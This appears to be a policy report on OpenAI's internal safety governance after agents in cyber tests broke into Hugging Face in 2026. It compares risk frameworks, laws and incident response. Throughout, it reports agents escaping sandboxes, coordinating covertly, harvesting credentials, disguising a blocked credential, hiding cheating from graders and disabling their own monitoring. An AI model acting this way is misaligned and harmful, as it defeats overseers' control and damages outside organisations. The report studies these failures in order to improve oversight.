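Other changes at OpenAI made the newspaper's account easy to believe. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* had reported that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam and the ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, had both left by August, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

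*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety and that OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also described an executive in charge of both. If these reports are right, the specialists in dangerous capabilities now work, directly or through Jain, under someone who is also responsible for research. But a history of reorganisations is not evidence that OpenAI disbanded this particular team.

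### One team or specialists in several?

Constantin's main objection was that no single team now "holds the whole picture". This matters for agents because their failures often involve more than one field. In the Hugging Face incident, a cyber specialist could have judged the hacking correctly and still missed why it mattered that agents on unrelated tasks were sharing a message board.

The three subjects in OpenAI's statement may also leave a gap. They match the three risk categories that OpenAI tracks closely under the 2025 framework, which puts long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) in a lower tier for further research. These are some of the most relevant risks for agents, and OpenAI mentions no lead for any of them in its statement. Its alignment researchers may well cover them, but a central team would have a clearer duty to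 notice if nobody did.

On the other hand, specialists who work alongside the researchers training a model can learn about a new ability perhaps weeks before a central team receives a version to test. They also understand the tests better. A generalist usually has to ask a biologist whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. And because the subject leads stay when a manager leaves, this arrangement is less vulnerable to the kind of turnover the Preparedness team has had.

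The events of 2026 do not show that a central team is enough. The break-in happened in mid-July, about two weeks before OpenAI supposedly disbanded its Preparedness team, so the company had that team, under a single head, while its staff were missing the early signs. The team may never have heard about those signs. If so, the fault lay in communication between groups, and splitting up the team would hardly improve that.

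A sensible compromise would be to place specialists in research teams and keep a small central group to combine their findings. OpenAI could argue that Jain and the Safety Advisory Group already do this, but Jain also has a whole safety organisation to run, and the advisory group mostly works from other people's reports. For agents, it seems worth paying a few people to look for connections between incidents full-time.

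### Which skills does an agent incident demand?

The Hugging Face break-in suggests that a laboratory's response team needs infrastructure staff who can recognise when a fault might also be evidence. Some of the trouble first looked like an infrastructure fault. According to Not For Private Gain, agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Rebuilding the service also wiped the agents' message board. Engineers naturally want to get a broken server running again, but an investigator would have wanted a copy of the board first.

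A taskforce needs alignment researchers to interpret what the agents are doing. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, were not running on these tests. Someone who studies how models misbehave might have treated the messages between agents as a reason to stop, or at least to turn on the monitors.

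After agents break in, security responders have to shut them out and identify what they took. At Hugging Face, the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. Inside OpenAI's network, they gained administrator access and read hundreds of stored credentials, such as passwords and access keys, which somebody then has to replace.

The company also needs lawyers, because Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and OpenAI has legal duties under California's AI safety law. Finally, someone has to talk to the victims. OpenAI technically notified Services Australia by emailing a generic account, but the email didn't promptly reach anyone who could act.

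On paper, the Safety and Security Committee covers much of this. Nakasone has led large cyber organisations, Kolter and Christiano know the alignment research, Seligman is a lawyer, and D'Angelo has run technology at a very large internet company. No member is known to specialise in communicating with victims. The committee was weaker during the break-in because Christiano did not join until September.

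But directors oversee a response after the fact, while OpenAI's incident response teams answer the alerts. There appears to be no comparable public list of those teams' members or professions, so the committee's impressive membership is only modest evidence that the company has the right people on duty. OpenAI moved staff to safety work after the incident, which may have filled some gaps, but it did not say what skills they had.

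### The Frontier Risk Council

On December 10, 2025, before any of this happened, OpenAI announced plans for another source of security expertise, a Frontier Risk Council of cyber defenders. These defenders could tell the company whether a model's new skill would help an attacker or whether ordinary defences would stop it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever formed the council. The announcement described a plan, and Coulton's brief item listed no members, chair or starting date. OpenAI does sometimes follow through on such plans. Earlier in 2025, it set up an eight-person council to advise on users' wellbeing, according to Rogelberg.

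OpenAI named CrowdStrike as the security firm it brought in to help with the Hugging Face investigation. This is weak evidence about the council, because investigating a break-in is a different job from advising on future models. A company can hire a firm to start work within hours and give it access to confidential logs. Council members with full-time jobs elsewhere would have been more useful months earlier, when OpenAI was deciding how to isolate a test of its models' hacking skills.

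## Who sets the remit, and what powers does it give?

A risk body that can only give advice can do little, however expert its members are. At AI laboratories, the remit can come from a policy written by the company's managers, a board-level decision or agreement, or the law. The source matters most when the body becomes inconvenient to managers, who can rewrite their own policy but can't repeal a law.

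OpenAI has bodies of each type. A company policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets the Safety Advisory Group's role. The board created the Safety and Security Committee, and two state attorneys general later obtained promises about its powers. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee risk, because of European rules.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The latest known version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the second, from April 15, 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates and governs its models.

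A review starts when a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report covers the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It can also include an existing model released in a new way, for example if OpenAI decides to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group has the final say.

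On almost everything else, the group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a designee decides. That person also decides whether to accept any risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. OpenAI says its leaders can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster".

There is a reasonable case for the rule against filibusters, because a deadlocked committee could delay an urgent restriction as easily as a launch. But the framework already has a fast track for emergencies, in which the group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with executives. The rule therefore seems to matter mainly when executives would rather not wait for advice.

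The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the executives' decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

Amendments to the framework follow the same process as launches. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, then the executives decide. The executives can therefore change the framework that is meant to restrain them, subject to the board.

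The 2025 revision shows how an amendment can narrow the group's remit. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and that rules on product use could deal with it better. That may well be right, but it also meant that a model's skill at persuading people would no longer trigger a review by the group.

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. It would have to admit the change publicly, conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

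### Has OpenAI published the revision it announced?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by mid-November 2026. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the rewriting as already under way.

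Parts of the new approach have since appeared in separate posts, such as OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases. In its November 18 post, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before moving to the next stage of development or use. It said its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This wording is weaker than the 2025 framework, which makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. OpenAI may have worded the post loosely without intending a change, and a published revision would clarify this.

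The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On September 1, 2026, it designated Astra as its first Critical model, apparently with the old framework still in place. OpenAI had not quite promised the update, and it had strengthened its safeguards by then. But the update was supposed to explain how the company would handle Critical models, and outsiders needed that explanation before the first one arrived.

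### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The three companies' policies use similar triggers for a review. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The three differ more in who decides and who may change the rules.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before deploying it, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amendments to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust. On paper, this gave Anthropic's executives less freedom than OpenAI's to rewrite their own policy.

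Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and sets a lower alert threshold so that staff have time to prepare. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff draw up a response plan. Under the February 2025 edition, that plan went to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", with three councils listed as examples and joined by "and/or". Senior people would therefore look at the plan, but the edition did not specify which of them made the final decision.

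| Question | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (2025 version) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover | Signs that a model may need stronger safeguards | A model reaches an alert threshold |
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | Internal teams, with feedback from inside and outside the company | Staff who prepare the response plan |
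| Who decides? | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more corporate councils |
| Who can reverse the decision? | Board | No separate appeal; board and Trust see the decision before deployment | Not specified |
| Who can amend the policy? | Executives, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Board, after consulting the Trust | Not specified |

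### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic weakened its best-known commitment even though changes to its policy need board approval. In the original 2023 policy, the company promised unconditionally to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Under the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, it commits to delay only in narrower circumstances, chiefly when it has a significant lead over its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

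Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors carried on. Anthropic also gave the more practical reason that its tests often produced ambiguous results, which made it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also doubted that a single company could achieve the security Anthropic had promised for the most capable models without help from governments.

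In place of the pledge, Anthropic committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts review some of the reports. The schedule makes reviews more regular, because a report is due whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

METR's Chris Painter, who had seen a draft, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Making a pause depend on having a lead is also a problem. A company with a comfortable lead can stop for a few months without falling behind, so the pledge was most valuable when competitors were close, and Anthropic withdrew it for that situation.

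Kaplan's argument still has some merit, because the world may be no safer if a careful company pauses alone and a careless one takes its place. But the same argument works against almost any expensive safeguard, so it needs a limit. OpenAI's clause on competitors at least sets one, by requiring the company to remain more protective than the developer it is responding to. Anthropic's new policy is probably a more honest description of what the company would do under pressure, but it gives an internal reviewer less to cite when asking for a halt.

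### The board and the two attorneys general

OpenAI's board at first asked its Safety and Security Committee only to make recommendations. In September 2024, the board added the power to delay launches. At the same time, OpenAI said the committee would receive regular reports on assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after their release.

The strongest statement of its powers dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have challenged the restructuring. Based on commitments from OpenAI, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection and California's signed a memorandum of understanding.

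Under those commitments, the committee stays with the nonprofit and oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

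Under the agreements, the committee can stop a release even if the model falls below High in every category that the Preparedness Framework tracks. For example, it could block a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions. A committee that could only enforce the framework might have no grounds to object to such a model.

OpenAI's published policies do not yet reflect this. The 2025 framework gives the power of reversal to the board, not the committee. That was understandable when the framework was published, six months before the agreements, but in May 2026 OpenAI was still referring readers to the same appendix for details of its deployment governance. An employee who relied on the framework would underestimate the committee's powers.

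The agreements explicitly let the committee halt releases, but it is less clear how far it could go in stopping a training run. The committee can also act only on problems it learns about. Still, OpenAI would find it much harder to withdraw a commitment to two state attorneys general than to edit its own policy.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

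### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules come closest to specifying which risk bodies a laboratory should have. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

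A company that signs the code's safety chapter must say who is responsible for four jobs: overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. The code suggests a board committee for the oversight role but allows other suitable independent bodies. It does not require a new committee, so a company can assign the work to people it already has.

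OpenAI has done this through its corporate structure. Its governance framework makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the code, and the Irish company's board oversees risk for EU purposes. Those directors have a legal duty that the Safety Advisory Group lacks. But a subsidiary's board may have little influence over a model that another part of the company builds in California. The framework also does not explain how the Irish directors would resolve a disagreement with OpenAI's chief executive.

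The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, with exceptions such as a model similar to one already shown to be safe. Their review is narrower than a company-wide audit because they examine a model rather than whether its developer followed its own procedures.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, but it doesn't prescribe a particular committee. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

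SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an outside audit. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a modest sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

The law matters for internal bodies mainly because it turns a company's published procedures into legal obligations. Companies therefore have reason to choose carefully which procedures they publish as their legal framework. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as that legal framework and keeps its Preparedness Framework separate. When it introduced the new framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

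The legal document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the framework's. It also returns harmful manipulation to the company's written remit, which overlaps with the persuasion risks that OpenAI dropped in 2025. But OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and has set no detailed risk tiers for it, so there is no clear test for when to act.

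The legal document is weaker in another respect. Its top cybersecurity tier has the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but it omits the Framework's rule on halting development. OpenAI says only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. The promise to halt development therefore seems to rest on company policy, and a regulator enforcing SB 53 may struggle to rely on it.

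The two documents also have different rules for amendments. The Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness (a post that OpenAI may no longer have) and other senior people can propose changes to the legal framework. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are required. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board oversee material changes, and OpenAI has to publish its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders will learn of a change soon after it happens.

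New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. It also creates a state office to oversee developers. The act doesn't require companies to set up a new internal risk body, but the deadline could change how existing ones work, because it leaves an incident team little time to brief a committee that meets occasionally. Someone on duty will need the authority to decide that an event is reportable.

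### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI chief executives signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, goes further than either state law on companies' internal governance. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and although Trump has called it "morally binding", nobody can sue over it.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. Another official will build a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and other problems. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting on October 15.

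OpenAI has linked the accord to the agreements it signed on November 16 with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro quoted the company as saying that the work supports its commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi accepted that the agreements plausibly meet the accord, but argued that they fall short of a separate promise Altman made on September 12 to give evaluators the same access as employees.

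The four organisations' assessments address particular questions, such as whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and are not necessarily audits. An auditor of internal controls would check whether the Safety Advisory Group received the right reports and whether executives recorded their reasons for overruling it. That kind of audit would be more useful to readers who want to know whether such groups have real influence.

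| Requirement | Internal body | Disclosure | Outside audit | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assigned oversight role, such as a board committee | Framework and model reports to regulators; some public summaries | Independent model evaluations in many cases; no general company audit | August 2025; enforcement of the AI Act's duties from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No particular body; governance practices required | Public framework, model reports and incident reports to the state | No | January 1, 2026 |
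| New York's RAISE Act | No particular body | Public framework and incident reports to the state | No | January 1, 2027 |
| White House Accord | Board committee | Separate federal reporting system planned | Yes, but voluntary | Signed September 29, 2026 |

### When a model reaches Critical

To see how these rules fit together, suppose the imaginary coding agent from the beginning of this report turns out to be much better at hacking than OpenAI expected. Halfway through development, its test scores suggest that it has reached the Critical level.

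OpenAI's staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, using the fast track if the danger is urgent. The group can choose to consult outside experts. If it agrees that the agent is Critical, the rule on halting development applies.

The chief executive then decides when the halt can end, after the Safety Advisory Group assesses the proposed safeguards and makes a recommendation. The framework contains detailed examples of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical, so the chief executive would be judging the agent against a standard that the company had only just written.

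The Safety and Security Committee can demand the reports and question the chief executive's decision. If the committee opposes releasing the agent, it can use its powers under the 2025 agreements to require more safeguards or stop the release. The full board can also reverse the decision. But the framework does not require the chief executive to get the committee's approval first, so the directors have to choose to intervene.

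OpenAI has to report on the model to European regulators and publish a report under California law, but neither set of rules requires government approval before the launch. The Safety Advisory Group is the only group that the framework expects the chief executive to hear from, and the rule against filibusters allows the chief executive to decide without hearing from it.

OpenAI has faced this situation once, with Astra, and its public account leaves out who made the decisions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, it confirmed the designation and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Both posts use "we" throughout and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security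 Committee. Under the framework, employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, but the public has no such right.

Whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development is also debatable. In August, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that Astra was not yet officially Critical, and that it had specified suitable safeguards by the time Astra was. But in its governance framework, OpenAI had described treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. By that practice, the halt should have applied from August 7 unless a Critical standard already existed, and OpenAI had not published one.

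## Which agent activities does the remit cover, and who can stop them?

OpenAI's formal reviews concentrate on releases, but the known damage its agents caused happened during training and testing. Before July 2026, the company's monitoring did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to most of the work its strongest models do. It also expects on-call staff to pause an agent if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes, which is much faster than a committee could act.

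### Coverage from training to general release

An agent passes through roughly five stages: training, capability testing, internal deployment, limited release to selected customers and general release. The stages overlap because staff often test a model that is still in training.

Before July 2026, OpenAI's rules were most detailed for the two release stages. The legal framework it published on May 28 covered released models, and applied to internal models only "in some cases", where those models might get around oversight. The Preparedness Framework covered earlier stages, but it required safeguards during development only for a model at the Critical level.

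Monitoring was more extensive than formal review. OpenAI ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents. It had considered these its riskiest activities because they combine advanced models with access to tools and sensitive systems. It did not run the monitors on the ExploitGym tests.

This gap has no obvious scientific reason. Measuring the models' full abilities meant removing safeguards that block dangerous actions, but a monitor that only watches should have little effect on a model's score.

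On August 7, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. By August 18, it also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was trained or tested with tools. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, coverage at the end of October included all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

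| Stage | OpenAI before July 2026 | OpenAI by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Monitors on many frontier runs; formal review mainly when a severe risk seemed likely | Monitors on every reinforcement learning run for models at Astra's level or above |
| Capability testing | Sandboxes and network-security alerts; no chain-of-thought monitors on the ExploitGym tests | Monitors on every test of models at Astra's level or above; stronger isolation |
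| Internal deployment | Tests before use; monitors on most use of coding agents | Monitors on all internal Codex traffic and all use of Astra with tools |
| Limited release | Safety Advisory Group review; safeguards in the product | No published change to the review; restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber tools |
| General release | Safety Advisory Group review; safeguards in the product | No published change to the review; monitoring of some outside use; safeguards that can pause an agent's task |

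The monitoring coverage OpenAI claimed in October does not quite match what it required in August. In August, it required monitoring for every model at Sol's level or above. In October, it claimed complete coverage of training and tests only for models at Astra's level, and coverage of "most workloads" for other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI may have been summarising loosely, or some work with Sol may still lack the required monitoring.

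Anthropic and Google are harder to compare at this level of detail. The capability thresholds in their frameworks help determine when a formal review starts, but outsiders cannot learn from them which training runs or tests have live monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic credited its guardrails with preventing the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to pause work. However, Anthropic has disclosed that it discovered its models' three break-ins only by searching old runs, which counts against a strong version of this claim. Google's break-ins happened during a contractor's tests, so a remit limited to Google's own systems would not have covered them.

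### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in. It is hard to tell who made which decision because, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the company's account includes almost nothing about what its employees were thinking.

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom it told, if anyone. It is also unclear whether the team could have stopped the training run, though OpenAI's incident plan did give employees a way to report the problem.

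The framework that OpenAI published on May 28 listed evading a developer's controls as a form of "loss of control". Agents had done this two days earlier. But an employee who consulted the framework might have concluded that it did not apply, since the model was still in training. A clear duty to escalate would have required the team to tell someone with authority over the run and the software service the agents were misusing, no matter how far the model was from release.

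A warning would have been most useful in the following two weeks. On June 11, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on the company's talk at a security conference. The new model had access to the same service and could benefit from messages that earlier agents had left there. It appears to be the model that later led the break-in.

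On June 27, on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym tests could continue. Responders had already found agents using the service as a message board and as a route into other systems. OpenAI's technical report does not identify who accepted the advice. A duty to escalate would have required the on-call staff to pass the case to an alignment specialist and a senior manager, even if they thought the network was safe. In fact, agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before and kept using it until July 4.

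The agents then crashed the service, and on July 5 responders discovered the administrator-level compromise and opened a security incident. They had the authority to take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. One team had seen the board in May and on-call staff had found it in June, so a duty to escalate would have had to bring both observations to these leaders. The rebuild cleared the board, but responders had preserved the old storage, so someone could probably still have read the messages.

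OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7. It has not disclosed who approved the restart or who could have refused it. A duty to escalate would have required the approver to have the earlier warnings and an alignment specialist's opinion before deciding. Intervening would also have been easiest before the restart, because the tests had already stopped. The security team had fixed the flaws it knew about, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

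The break-in was over by the time of the July 19 alert. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, as a customer worried about its own data. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the alert arrived at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine in OpenAI's research cluster. The responders had the authority to stop the tests, but they first had to work out which activity had caused the alert. They also had to find every copy of the models involved, and it took until July 29 to shut down one little-used version.

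The claim that escalation would have prevented the break-in is an inference. Keeping the tests stopped on July 7 would almost certainly have prevented this particular break-in, because agents in those tests carried it out. The effect of acting in May is less certain. If OpenAI had closed the message board, the later model could not have learned from it, but OpenAI believes that agents began communicating without permission as a side effect of training them to work in teams. They might therefore have found another way to communicate, as they did after the July rebuild.

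### OpenAI's revised incident plan

In May, OpenAI had separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, so when an agent broke into a server during a test, each group might assume the other was handling the wider problem.

OpenAI is developing severity levels for the new misalignment procedure in its AI safety plan. The levels will determine when staff must escalate behaviour such as an agent trying to leave a restricted environment, coordinating with other agents without permission or getting around another company's security. The plan will specify which teams must respond, including safety and security staff. It will also clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and approve a restart.

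Much of this was unfinished in August, when OpenAI described the procedure in the future tense. The company does not appear to have published the severity levels or the job titles of the people who can approve a restart. Given what happened after July 7, the restart rule matters as much as the power to stop.

OpenAI already had a rule for the most severe alerts. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

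On June 27, the tests continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop them. Under the new rule, if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe, staff could have continued the tests only with good evidence that the alert was false.

The responders appear to have the authority to stop a run, since OpenAI does not mention needing an executive's consent. But "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause", and a responder who does not know how managers will react to a mistake may hesitate to interrupt an expensive run. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee have no stated role in the first half-hour. That is sensible because a committee could not meet in time, but it makes the choice and training of on-call staff very important.

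Agents can also do a lot in 30 minutes. At Hugging Face, they went from first extracting secrets to sharing working credentials with one another in 26 minutes. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, so an agent might continue for an hour before anyone has to pause it. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants to shut down severe cases automatically.

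The rule helps only if someone classifies an alert as severe. TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı* reported two cases in early October in which models interfered with their own monitoring. OpenAI did not give either case top priority, and its systems did not stop the models automatically.

### Does the new monitoring work?

OpenAI's public evidence consists mainly of one simulation and one real incident. In the simulation, the company replayed the July agents' recorded activity with its current monitors switched on. Business Today reported that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene.

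This is OpenAI's own claim, and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* noted that the company had not published any independent validation. The result may also be flattering. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve how its monitors detect the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. If the current monitors include those improvements, OpenAI tested them on a case that had helped to shape them.

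The 30-hour figure also depends on the starting point. Agents reached the internet early on July 8, about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore seems to be counting from a later escape, probably on the night of July 9. Even so, 30 hours would be plenty of time for someone to stop a test if they took the alert more seriously than the on-call staff did in June.

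The September incident, in which a model escaped through DNS, is better evidence because OpenAI did not know in advance what the model would do. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was still under way, so the team had a chance to intervene. These figures also come from OpenAI, and the press reports do not include how long it took to stop the run.

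### The long-running agent that OpenAI paused

On July 20, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that it had earlier paused a long-running internal agent. The agent's model had disproved a conjecture in geometry and was unusually persistent in trying to finish its tasks.

In one test, staff asked the agent to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several participants had already used the agent's method in their own entries. On another task, a scanner blocked the agent from using a credential, so it disguised the credential and tried again.

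Safety controls that check one action at a time can miss this sort of behaviour, because each step may look acceptable on its own. Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and made it easier for users to see what the agent had done.

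OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The missed actions included a command that timed out but would otherwise have tried to shut down every process the agent was allowed to stop. Some reviewers might have considered that command more serious. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

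The monitor can pause a session, but the employee using the agent decides whether the pause was a false alarm and can let the agent continue. That employee probably understands the task best but also wants it finished. The arrangement seems fine for minor interruptions. If the agent has tried to leave the sandbox, someone with no stake in the task should decide whether it continues.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI did not apply the lesson widely enough. By July 20, its employees had been using the restored agent for several weeks, so the company probably knew by late June that a persistent agent might look for ways out of its sandbox. On July 7, it still restarted cyber tests without chain-of-thought monitors, using another persistent model. OpenAI does not mention the Safety Advisory Group in its account of the pause. A body that reviewed incidents across the company might have noticed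 that the tests carried the same danger.

### Apollo Research's proposals

Stix and colleagues anticipated some of these problems in 2025. Besides an internal deployment team and an oversight board, they recommended that companies:

- test for "scheming", meaning covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, before using a system internally, and put controls in place;
- restrict who can use the most advanced internal systems, and for what;
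- share information about internal systems with cleared staff and government agencies;
- prepare emergency plans with governments.

They intended these as layers of protection, so that one measure could catch a problem that another had missed.

The events of 2026 support the oversight bodies most strongly. A team responsible for technical monitoring and human review would have had good reason to ask why nobody was monitoring the ExploitGym tests. Staff could also have reported what they saw in late May to that team, which would have been an obvious choice.

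Better information could have helped too. Stix and colleagues wanted companies to write a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, before using the model internally. If the people who restarted the tests in July had read a card recording how the long-running agent had escaped its sandbox, it could have alerted them.

Limiting which employees could use the model would probably not have helped. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model that led the break-in, and the trouble came from what the agents could reach. Tests for scheming are also an imperfect fit, because the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and often wrote openly about it in their reasoning. Such tests might still have caught part of the problem, since some agents tried to hide their cheating from automated graders.

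The proposals' main weakness is that they focus on internal deployment, so oversight may begin too late. OpenAI's agents first misused the software service during training, before anyone would have asked a board to approve the model for wider internal use. Stix and colleagues chose a narrow subject and did not claim to cover every danger, but the 2026 incidents suggest that the kind of body they proposed should also oversee training and testing, at least for models that can use tools.

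### What false alarms and delays cost

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered, though this varied widely between tasks. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. Otherwise, the new restrictions could have delayed the research meant to make the models safer.

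Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse or unauthorised behaviour. The safeguards could then slow, pause or stop a task, including a long-running one unrelated to cybersecurity. A customer who leaves an agent working overnight may not discover until morning that it stopped early on.

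A false alarm that pauses one run for an hour delays research much less than a serious incident does. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which is as much time as a run would lose to 336 one-hour pauses.

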